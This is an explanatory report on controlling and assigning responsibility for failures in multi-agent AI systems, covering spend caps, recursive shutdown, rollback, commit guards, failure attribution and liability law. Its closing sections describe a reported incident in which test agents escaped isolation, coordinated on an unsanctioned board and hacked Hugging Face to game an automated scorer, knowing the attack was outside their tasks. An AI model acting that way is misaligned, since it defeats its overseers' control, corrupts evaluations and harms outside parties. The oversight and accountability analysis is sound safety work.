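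Even with live monitoring, someone has to decide which patterns are harmful and step in before the harm is done. Monitoring gives that person better information, but not the time, training, authority or expertise to intervene meaningfully. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations assign oversight only with all four.

Watching patterns would also have missed the flood claim, because the agents exchanged messages in the usual way and only the content was misleading. Bohr's approach therefore seems a useful addition to checks on individual results but a poor replacement for them. It works best for harms a company can define in advance, such as a total above a cap. Software can often block those without waiting for a person.

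### Limiting the damage

Agents keep working until somebody detects the error. If the payment agent can make ten payments a minute of up to $5,000 each, and staff take six minutes to stop it, the insurer could lose $300,000. Capping automatic payments at $50,000 an hour would limit the loss to that amount, even if nobody noticed the error for the rest of the hour.

Reid and colleagues recommend that platforms cap the number of sub-agents running at once, how often they call outside services and the resources they use. Without a cap, the number of agents can grow quickly. If an orchestrator starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and so on for five rounds, the system contains 364 agents. A limit of 20 would stop this in the third round. The platform has to count the agents because each agent may have information only about the ones it started.

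Caps can also block legitimate work. After a storm, the insurer may have good reason to pay ten times as many claims as usual. It makes sense to hold payments above the cap for a staff member, who can raise the limit, instead of rejecting them.

#### Pausing

A pause is less drastic than a shutdown because it keeps the agents' working state for investigators and lets unaffected work continue. The insurer could pause the payment agent while the intake agent goes on accepting new claims. Reid and colleagues stress that reviewers need the authority to pause agents, revoke their access to tools, or switch a process to manual. Without such powers, a reviewer who can only reject claims one at a time cannot stop a fault that affects all of them.

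Pausing an agent partway through a step can cause errors. If the payment agent stops after sending the money but before marking the claim as paid, whoever takes over may pay it again. The insurer should therefore stop agents between steps where possible, and check any interrupted step before restarting them.

#### Shutting down sub-agents

Sub-agents can keep running after the orchestrator stops, so Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown. When the orchestrator stops, it tells its sub-agents to stop, and they pass the signal to any agents they have started. The system should first block new agents from starting, then send the signal. Otherwise, an agent could start another one just before stopping.

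An orchestrator that crashes cannot send a signal, so Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how long each agent can run. With a five-minute limit, an orphaned sub-agent runs for at most five minutes. For longer tasks, the platform could let agents renew their time while the parent is still running.

Even a complete shutdown does not stop a payment already in the bank's queue. Zhu and Wang's barrier is meant to close this gap.

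### Returning to an earlier state

Once the agents have stopped, the insurer can start to repair the damage by rolling back to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the system's state. It finds where the error entered, restores the last checkpoint before that point, fixes the cause and runs the task again. If it skips the fix, the agents may well make the same mistake.

The most recent checkpoint often already contains the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a median of 5 recorded steps between an error and its first visible symptom. In one of its collections of failed runs, the median was 5 steps for invented facts and 8.5 for misread observations. If the insurer saved a checkpoint after every step but kept only the last three, all three would often contain the error. It therefore has to keep checkpoints for longer than it usually takes to notice a problem.

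A checkpoint also has to cover everywhere the error could persist. In the AI Village, deleting the empty file would not have removed the 93 contacts from the agents' memories, and an agent could have used them to create the file again. But restoring the whole system also discards good work. If the agents have handled 300 other claims since the error, the insurer needs to be able to roll back one claim at a time. It also has to find any other claims that used the wrong figure.

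Databases solve part of this problem with transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) applies nested transactions to agents. A sub-agent's changes remain tentative until its parent lets it commit them, and if the work is aborted, the system restores the earlier state. In the claims pipeline, the assessment agent's figure would stay provisional until the orchestrator accepted it.

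This works well for records that the insurer controls. It can cover payments and emails only if the system holds them until the end, so the insurer has to decide how long a customer should wait so that errors are easier to correct.

### When an action cannot be undone

Restoring the insurer's database does not bring back money that has reached the customer's account. The restored record would also show the claim as unpaid, so the agents might pay it again. The insurer therefore needs a record of outside actions that survives any rollback.

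For actions like these, the insurer can use a compensating action, which makes up for the effect without erasing it. If the pipeline has booked a repair firm, paid the customer and sent her a confirmation, the insurer might send a corrected letter, ask for the overpayment back and cancel the repair. Software engineers use the term "saga" for a series of steps that each have a planned compensating action.

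Compensation is often incomplete. The repair firm may charge a cancellation fee, and the customer may already have spent the money. If an agent has sent her neighbour's file to the wrong address, the insurer can warn the neighbour and ask the recipient to delete the file, but it cannot undo the disclosure once someone has read it. Reid and colleagues note that once an action crosses an organisation's boundary, undoing it depends on cooperation, contracts or the law, all of which are much slower than agents. It therefore makes sense to concentrate human approval and holding periods on these actions.

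Retrying a request can repeat an action that has already succeeded. If a payment request times out, for example, the bank may or may not have received it. An idempotency key, a unique reference attached to the payment, lets the bank recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The agent has to use the same key for every attempt, because the bank will treat a request with a new key as a separate payment.

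### Acting on outdated information

Santos-Grueiro's experiments showed that a check for outdated information has to be part of the action itself. The insurer also has to decide what to check. Suppose a colleague edits the claim file after the payment agent reads it but before the agent pays. The claim gets a new version number whether the colleague adds a note or withdraws the approval, but only withdrawing the approval makes the payment wrong.

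*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, first released in September 2026) compares several such checks, which it calls commit guards. The study used 16 system administration operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. In most trials, another program changed something between the agent's read and its write. Some of these changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. The table shows the results on a real database, with 3,520 scripted decisions for each guard.

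| What the guard checks | Unsafe actions | Actions blocked after a harmless change | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| The conditions, just before the action | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether this record has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions, as part of the action | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Checking the conditions as part of the action gave the best result. For example, the database would pay a claim only if it was still approved, unpaid and for the same amount. The safe outcomes do not reach 100% because in many trials the action was no longer safe to take. They also include cases where the other program had already produced the right result.

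The 45.5% figure for a check just before the action is a worst case, because the researchers timed the change to fall between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, the same check let unsafe actions through in at most 0.2% of attempts. That rate may be acceptable for adding a note to a file, but perhaps not for making thousands of payments a day. The safer check took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to avoid it.

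#### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A guard can test only the conditions written into it. Zheng and colleagues tried five further hazards that the conditions did not cover, such as an approval that had expired or a file that another job had just started to use. The condition check let all five through. The two guards that detected changes stopped three of them, because those three happened to change the record the guards monitored.

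An organisation that is unsure of its list of conditions might therefore block its most dangerous actions whenever the record has changed at all, accepting that some of these blocks will be unnecessary. For routine actions, the condition check lets much more work through. In the busiest test, where most changes were harmless, it safely completed 78% of attempts, compared with 34% for the guard that blocked on any change to the record.

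Adding the missing condition may not be enough if that condition depends on another record. The researchers added a rule against deleting a file that another job was using. The rule still failed in all 100 trials in which the other job registered its use while the deletion was under way. It worked in all 100 trials once both programs had to lock the file's record first. In the claims pipeline, the payment agent and the staff who can withdraw an approval would have to acquire the same lock before acting.

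Checking whether somebody has already done the job also takes care. One faulty guard looked for a marker that the agent's own software leaves instead of checking the result, so it missed changes that others had made without the marker. An insurer with a similar guard could pay a claim that an employee had already paid by hand.

#### Keeping the agent out of the check

The software that runs the agent should store which version of the record the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues let the models supply the version number themselves, the share of unsafe actions rose from zero to 4.9%. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 44% of its proposals. Sometimes that number matched the new version, so the guard let the action through. The agents' stated confidence predicted which actions were unsafe little better than chance.

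An agent may also try again after a block. In a further test where no retry could be safe, the models retried 48% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a copy of the record that could be out of date. The rate fell to 27% when they were given the current record, to 5% when the message also explained that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition and its current value. These were small open-weight models, and stronger ones may retry less often. A clear message is very easy to add, but the guard still has to check every retry.

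## Can a failure be traced to an agent, a step and a person?

Besides recovering an overpayment, the insurer needs to know which agent caused the mistake, so that it can fix the right part of the pipeline, and whom that agent was acting for, so that someone is held accountable. Reid and colleagues call these causal attribution and principal attribution. An insurer can manage one without the other. Its log might record that a particular agent raised the limit on a claim, but not which employee asked for the change. Or every agent might have a named owner, but nobody can tell which one caused the mistake.

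### Why the cause can be hard to find

The record may be missing or split among the agents, since each holds only its own part of the exchange. If the insurer deletes an agent's context when a claim closes, nobody can later check what information that agent had.

The decisive step can be hard to identify even in a complete record. Later steps may look wrong only because they relied on an earlier mistake, and a run may contain several separate errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that 81% of the 143 runs in one annotated collection contained more than one error, with an average of four per run.

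Sometimes no single step caused the harm, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. Suppose a company caps credit at $100 per customer, and three service agents each give the same customer $40. The total is $120, and cancelling any one credit would have kept it under the cap. If a fourth agent also gives $40, the total is $160, and cancelling any one credit leaves $120, which is still over the cap. Reid and colleagues conclude that such an outcome can only be attributed to the whole set of agents.

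### What a useful log contains

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists in detail what to record. For each run, the log holds the task, the design of the system, and every agent's instructions and tools. For each step, it holds the step number, the agent's identity, and everything the agent received and produced. Each tool call has its own record of the inputs, the output and whether the call succeeded. An insurer would also want the time, the claim number, the model version and the person who requested the task.

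Failures are much easier to trace when the log records what each agent received. Chen and colleagues had an AI investigator examine 220 failed runs. It found the decisive step in 30% of them with the full log, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without either the inputs or the information about the system's design. Its accuracy at naming the agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

An invented log of the burst-pipe claim shows why the inputs matter. The plumber's invoice lists $2,900 for the pipe and $1,300 for the bathroom, so the insurer should have paid $2,900.

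| Entry | Agent | Received | Did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake 07 | Claim form, photographs, itemised invoice | Wrote "plumbing invoice, $4,200, includes earlier job" |
| 2 | Coverage 03 | Claim form, policy | Confirmed that the policy covers burst pipes |
| 3 | Assessment 12 | Photographs and the intake agent's note, but not the invoice | Approved $4,200 as a "typical cost for a burst pipe" |
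| 4 | Orchestrator 01 | Results of entries 2 and 3 | Told the payment agent to pay $4,200 |
| 5 | Payment 02 | Instruction to pay $4,200 | Checked the $5,000 limit and paid |

An investigator can work backwards from the payment. The payment agent paid what the orchestrator told it to, and the orchestrator had passed on the assessment agent's figure unchanged. The assessment agent was the first to treat the whole $4,200 as damage from the burst pipe. It had a warning that the invoice also covered another job but could not work out the right amount without the invoice, so it should have asked. The intake agent had both amounts but passed on only the total. Without the "Received" column, the investigator could not tell whether the assessment agent overlooked the warning or never got it.

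Which agent is responsible depends on the definition of responsibility. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success, which here is the intake agent's. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which the failure became inevitable. They would blame the assessment agent for missing the last good chance to recover if its job was to query unclear amounts. An insurer that wants to prevent a repeat can fix both steps, but if it also uses the result to decide which team answers for the loss, it should choose a definition before anything goes wrong.

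### Changing one step and running the claim again

Judging from the log, the vague note seems to have caused the overpayment, but the assessment agent might have approved $4,200 even with a clear one. The insurer can check this with a counterfactual test. It restores the pipeline to its state just after entry 1, changes the note to "$4,200, of which $2,900 is for the burst pipe", and reruns the remaining steps in a sandbox, so that no money moves. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses such tests to label training data. It corrects single actions in failed runs to see whether the runs then succeed, and inserts single faults into successful runs to see whether those runs then fail.

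Rerunning a claim once proves little, because outputs vary from run to run. Suppose the insurer runs the claim 20 times with the original note and overpays 14 times, then runs it 20 times with the clear note and overpays twice. This is good evidence that the note affects the payment. But if the insurer had instead changed something irrelevant, such as the file name of a photograph, and run the claim only once, it would have had a 30% chance of seeing the right payment and wrongly blaming the file name for the earlier error.

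Restoring the earlier state can also go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task and restored each one several times. The task was run by a fixed program instead of a language model, with tools that failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

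An investigator therefore has to compare an unchanged rerun with the original run, not just with other reruns. If the insurer rents the model from another company, exact replay may be impossible, and the investigator then has to rely on many repeats. As with a rollback, the investigator must also correct the error everywhere it has spread, such as in a claims database that already holds the $4,200 figure.

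Some failures have no decisive step. In customer-service tasks with a single agent, Naagarajan and Streif could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures. Most of the agents had stopped before finishing, although they could still have reached the goal.

### How well can AI find the cause?

Investigating failures by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm had assembled all but one of the systems, and their task was to answer questions that often required web research. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, marking the responsible agent and the decisive step. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their annotations.

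GPT-4o then tried to reach the same conclusions in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found an error, and repeatedly halving the log and keeping the half that seemed to contain the error. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5% of the time), and found the right step most often when it read step by step (14.2%). On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the step with any of the three methods.

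Newer methods help the model focus on the relevant parts of the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from which others, then traces how suspicious steps affected the result. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps, along with the steps directly connected to them. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and works back through the handoffs that led to it. The table shows their best results on Who&When.

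| Study and model | Right agent | Right step | Right step, shorter logs | Right step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o (2025) | 53% | 16% | 20% | 8% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | 72% | 53% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-plus | 72% | 50% | 59% | 31% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 46% | 52% | 33% |

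The table lists the 2025 step figure as 16% instead of 14.2% because it weights every log equally, as the later studies do, and there are more short logs than long ones.

Naagarajan and Streif calculate that always naming the last step, without reading anything, would be right for 12% of the longer logs. GPT-4o did worse than that in 2025, but newer methods do much better. Luo and colleagues gave their model the right answer to the original question, but the improvement doesn't seem to depend on this. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, without being given the answer, found the step in 55% of the shorter logs and 29% of the longer ones.

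Two other approaches scored higher on the longer logs. Claude Opus 4.8 with ordinary prompts scored 39% in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), though apparently on only 28 logs. FAMAS, an older method that runs the failed task many times and compares the results, scored 41% in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' comparison, but only 24% on the shorter logs.

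Very long runs remain difficult. Luo and colleagues' best result was 24% on a separate benchmark whose runs average 156 steps, although they used smaller models there. Scores are much higher when researchers plant the error. Deng and colleagues found the faulty step in 80% of 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which each failure comes from one inserted error. Real failures are often messier, so the original benchmark is probably a better guide to what an insurer could expect.

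Even in the original benchmark, a label that names one responsible agent cannot represent some failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 45% of the failures from the benchmark's one human-designed system ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the run. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason, so a correct name doesn't prove that it found the error. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the longer logs but the right step in only 7%.

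At this level of accuracy, the tools are useful for deciding where to look first. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the error in 72% of runs, which could save an investigator a lot of reading. The tools can also reveal patterns across many failures. In 2025, all three GPT-4o methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in the human-designed system, though they were often wrong about individual runs. An insurer could use such results to find the weakest part of its pipeline, but a person should check the evidence before anyone is blamed over a particular claim.

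### From the agent to a person

Even when the insurer knows which agent was at fault, it may not know which person was behind the action. If the whole claims department shares one account, the action can be traced only to the department. An agent with its own identity may still take requests from six claims handlers, so the log has to record which handler requested each task.

The handler is accountable for the instruction, and the agent's named owner is accountable for how the agent was set up. The log should therefore record who held each role at the time.

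Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability in advance, for example to the owner of a system or the person who approves its use. That person then has to respond to a failure even when no single agent was decisive, as with the four $40 credits. This doesn't settle whether that person or the company is legally liable.

### How much should the insurer keep?

A full log copies everything the agents saw, which may include a customer's bank details and photographs of her home. Investigators can read it, and so can any outside AI service that analyses it. The insurer can reduce the exposure by storing a reference to each document instead of a copy, and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. But if the insurer deletes the invoice after a year, the log will show that the intake agent read it, but not what it contained. It therefore makes sense to keep the documents for at least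 as long as a customer can dispute the decision.

Storage needs can also grow quickly. If each step adds 1,000 words and every agent receives all the earlier text, saving the complete input at every step of a 100-step run means storing about 5 million words. Saving each message once and recording which agents received it reduces this to about 100,000.

Analysing the log also costs money, but reading more of it does not necessarily improve accuracy. On the 156-step runs, Luo and colleagues' method used about 22,000 tokens per run, while reading the log step by step used up to 950,000 and was less accurate. The insurer can therefore keep a complete log of consequential actions, such as payments, and have the software examine only the relevant parts.

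### Stated reasons are weaker evidence

The burst-pipe log also contains the assessment agent's reason for approving $4,200, which was that it was a "typical cost for a burst pipe". This reason is less reliable than the rest of the log because the model wrote it, while software outside the agent recorded what the agent received and did.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment showing that a model's behaviour can depend on something its explanation might never mention. Researchers placed the same false claim either in a model's own earlier reasoning or in text from a user, a tool or a memory file. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from an outside source. Because the wording was identical, researchers could detect the source's influence only by changing the source.

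A model's text can also leave out information that is present in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to use the internal activity of small models to find the decisive step. For one version of Qwen, the classifier found the step in 48% of the shorter logs, compared with 14% for the model's best written answers. Training may account for part of the gap, because only the classifier had learned from labelled examples.

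Stated reasons are still useful as leads, because the insurer can test them by rerunning the claim. If the assessment agent really compared the bill with typical costs, it should question the same note with $9,000 in place of $4,200. If it repeatedly approves $9,000 as "typical", its stated reason probably had little to do with the decision.

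## Who is responsible when interacting agents cause harm?

An investigation can show which agent made a mistake and whom it was acting for, but that does not settle who has to pay. Suppose a hardware retailer tells its purchasing agent to order 1,000 lamps at €10 each. The agent sends "quantity: 1,000" to a wholesaler's sales agent, which counts in cartons of ten. The sales agent replies to confirm 1,000 cartons, or 10,000 lamps, for €100,000. The purchasing agent accepts, and the retailer ends up with €90,000 of stock it does not want.

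The wholesaler's agent misread the quantity, and the retailer's agent accepted a total ten times the correct amount. Each company can blame the other's agent, and both can blame the firms that sold them the software.

### Owning, explaining and paying

Operational ownership means being in charge of how an agent runs. The purchasing manager who owns the retailer's agent has to pause it, call the wholesaler and stop the same thing from happening next month. A duty to explain is an obligation to tell somebody entitled to ask, such as an auditor or a regulator, what happened, and to support that account with records. Legal liability is an obligation a court can enforce, such as paying compensation or changing a business practice.

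Different responsibilities for the harm can fall on different parties. The manager owns the agent, but the company would normally pay. The wholesaler might have to hand over its logs even if a court later decides that it did nothing wrong.

Naming someone as an agent's owner can also be a way to pass blame down. Medsker and Virmani argue in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that "autonomous" systems often rely on the hidden work of people such as content moderators and junior operators, who can then be exposed to liability. A retailer would be doing something similar if it named a junior buyer as the owner of an agent she had no power to pause.

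### Who pays for the lamps?

The simplest rule holds each organisation responsible for the actions of any agent it deploys, as if they were its own. This helps outsiders because they know whom to claim from. But both companies deployed an agent here, so the rule makes both responsible without determining how to split the €90,000 between them.

In most legal systems, their contract depends more on how each side's messages would reasonably be understood than on what either side privately intended. The confirmation was for 10,000 lamps and the retailer's agent accepted it, so the retailer has probably bought that many, though small changes to the facts could reverse that result.

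| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The retailer's agent accepted 10,000 lamps, and the wholesaler had no reason to doubt the order | Retailer |
| An employee of the wholesaler saw the order and realised it was a mistake | Wholesaler |
| The contract requires a person at the retailer to approve orders above €20,000, and nobody did | Wholesaler |
| The wholesaler's agent raised the quantity after both agents had agreed on 1,000 | Wholesaler |

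Establishing what a company "realised" is harder when only software handled the order. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court decided the trading platform had no right to cancel the trades. Because the programs were deterministic, the majority looked at what the programmer had known. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer does not decide in advance how it will respond to an order for lamps.

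The retailer could also sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". What counts as reasonable depends partly on the cost of precautions. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose holding unusually large orders for review would cost the retailer €500 a year, and the chance of a €90,000 mistake is 2% a year. The expected loss is €1,800 a year, so by Hand's test the retailer would be careless not to review them. The wholesaler could have avoided the mistake just as cheaply by stating its units.

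But courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between companies that have a contract. The retailer might therefore never get to argue about who was careless.

A product liability claim does not require proof of carelessness. The retailer would claim from the vendor, arguing that a purchasing agent is defective if it accepts a tenfold increase without flagging it. Such a claim may not cover the cost of unwanted stock, and under the revised EU rules it does not. The retailer could still claim under its contract with the vendor, but software contracts often cap what the vendor must pay. If the cap is one year's fee of €12,000, the retailer bears most of the loss.

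When several parties are liable, the amount a claimant can collect from each depends on the liability rule. Suppose a court finds the retailer 30% at fault for a €90,000 loss, the wholesaler 50% and the vendor 20%, and no cap applies. The retailer bears €27,000 itself and can claim €63,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the whole €63,000 from either the wholesaler or the vendor, and whichever pays can then claim the other's share. If the vendor is bankrupt, the wholesaler bears the full €63,000. If each party instead owes only its own share, the wholesaler pays €45,000 and the retailer loses the vendor's €18,000. Joint liability is therefore especially useful to claimants in open settings, where they may never find out who was behind one of the agents.

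All these sums assume that the extra lamps are worthless. If the retailer can resell them for €6 each, the loss is only €36,000.

### The revised EU directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product, so it can cover AI agents. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. Member states implement the directive through their own laws.

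The directive would not help the retailer, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property or data that they use only for work. A sole trader is a natural person, but still could not claim for the 9,000 lamps because they are undamaged.

The directive could matter much more if interacting agents harmed a consumer. Suppose a man's home energy agent and his electricity supplier's agent agree to switch off his heating during peak demand. The night is colder than forecast, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins his kitchen. He could claim against the makers of both agents if both were defective. The supplier counts as a manufacturer even if it built its agent only for its own use. A company that buys an agent also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside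 the original maker's control and then puts it into service.

The claimant has to prove that an agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which is difficult when he never saw the agents' messages. If he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company fails to do so, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and he can show that it is likely. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions.

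Several other provisions suit harms that arise between agents:

- In judging whether an agent was defective, the court has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. It would not be enough for a maker to show that its agent worked well alone.
- If both makers are liable, the man can recover his full loss from either. The one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law.
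- A maker cannot reduce what it owes him because a third party's action also contributed to the damage.
- No contract term can limit or exclude a maker's liability to him.

The makers' best defence may be that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. They could argue that no available test would have shown how the two agents would behave together. The outcome will depend largely on whether courts accept this argument, which should be weaker where a joint sandbox test would have revealed the problem.

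Claims can also come years after the damage. The man has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, within an overall limit of normally ten years. A company that deletes its agents' logs after one year may have no evidence to rebut a presumption.

The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani note. Negligence claims involving AI therefore still depend mainly on national law.

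### Blaming the agent

Engineers call a system autonomous if it can work without a prompt at every step. For philosophers who follow Kant, autonomy is the capacity to act on principles one has reflected on and endorsed, and this capacity makes a person morally responsible. Current agents are autonomous only in the engineers' sense, and people chose their goals and permissions. Medsker and Virmani think the wholesaler would be confusing the two meanings if it argued that nobody was at fault because its agent acted autonomously.

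Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm (section 1714.46, FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that others share the fault.

If Californian law applied, the wholesaler could not escape liability by saying that its agent chose to count in cartons. It could still point out that the retailer's agent accepted a clearly stated total. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right, since it removes one excuse without determining who should pay.

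### Should roles or fault decide?

Companies and lawmakers can assign responsibility by role before anything goes wrong, or leave the courts to assign it by fault afterwards.

The best argument for assigning responsibility by role is that it works even when nobody can establish the cause. Current tools often miss the decisive step, and some failures don't have one. If the two companies had agreed that the wholesaler pays for any confusion over units, because it writes the catalogue, they could have settled the claim in a day without hiring experts to study the logs. The wholesaler could also have insured itself against such losses and would have had a strong reason to label its cartons clearly.

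Critics can reply that a fixed rule makes everyone else less careful. A retailer that never pays for mistakes about units has less reason to check its totals. The contract can reduce this problem by making the retailer cover part of every loss, say the first €10,000, like the excess on an insurance policy.

A harder objection to answer is that the stronger party usually writes the roles. A large wholesaler could require every small shop to accept all losses from ordering errors. Lawmakers can ban such terms, as the EU directive does for injured people, but small businesses often have less protection than consumers.

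The case for fault-based liability is that the loss falls on whoever could have prevented it and didn't. A careful company does not have to pay for harm caused by a careless partner, and a court can consider facts that the contract's drafters did not foresee. If the wholesaler had received ten complaints about its cartons and ignored them, most people would want that to count against it.

One drawback is that lawyers and technical experts could easily use up much of the €90,000, and each company has only its own half of the record. Disclosure rules and presumptions like those in the EU directive make a case cheaper to prove, but only for claims the directive covers. Courts also have few settled standards for the care a company should take when it connects its agents to someone else's. They develop these standards case by case, usually more slowly than agents are changing.

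A company can be at fault even if none of its agents made an identifiable mistake. Another objection is that there may be no fault to find, since Medsker and Virmani write that when an agentic system goes wrong, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". But in the earlier example of the four $40 credits, the company set a cap and did not make its agents share a running total. A court could find that careless without deciding which of the four credits was one too many.

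It seems sensible to combine the two approaches, using roles to decide who compensates an injured outsider and fault to decide how the companies then divide the cost. The EU directive's rules on joint liability work roughly like this. Between two businesses, assigning liability by role suits small, frequent errors, but a rare and expensive error can justify the cost of investigating fault.

### The Hugging Face break-in

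In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in August.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later joined the attack. Some agents became orchestrators without being assigned the role. The busiest orchestrator gave out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

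Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete legitimately, so these agents wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's own investigation indicated the intruders were after the answers. Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive is probably better because they had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, although written reasoning does not always reflect why an agent acted. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in.

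The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, though the investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

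The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards (Greenblatt, 2026). This is the most important limit of their report for liability, because the report establishes much about what the agents did but not whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

This case is simpler than the order for lamps in one respect, because OpenAI ran all of the agents. It would therefore be responsible for the attack under a rule based on roles, and nobody would need to work out which of the 700 agents mattered most. Under a rule based on fault, its responsibility would depend on whether it should have foreseen the danger and done more to prevent it.

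### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. No court has ruled on the allegations. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before it, and that the company told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

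OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, so the dispute is mostly about whether the company was careless and whether it misled people. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If every lab has the problem, perhaps none of them knows how to prevent it, but it is also harder for any of them to call it unforeseeable.

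The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that the public shares. Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI operates, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The complaint does not seek compensation for Hugging Face's losses. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted the customers OpenAI allegedly misled. Even then, an order to change its testing might affect the company more than the penalties.

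Bonta does not need to show which agent did what, because the complaint is about decisions people at OpenAI made. The company would also gain little from blaming its agents' autonomy. Section 1714.46 might not apply to this kind of lawsuit, but the complaint already treats talk of "rogue" AI as a distraction.

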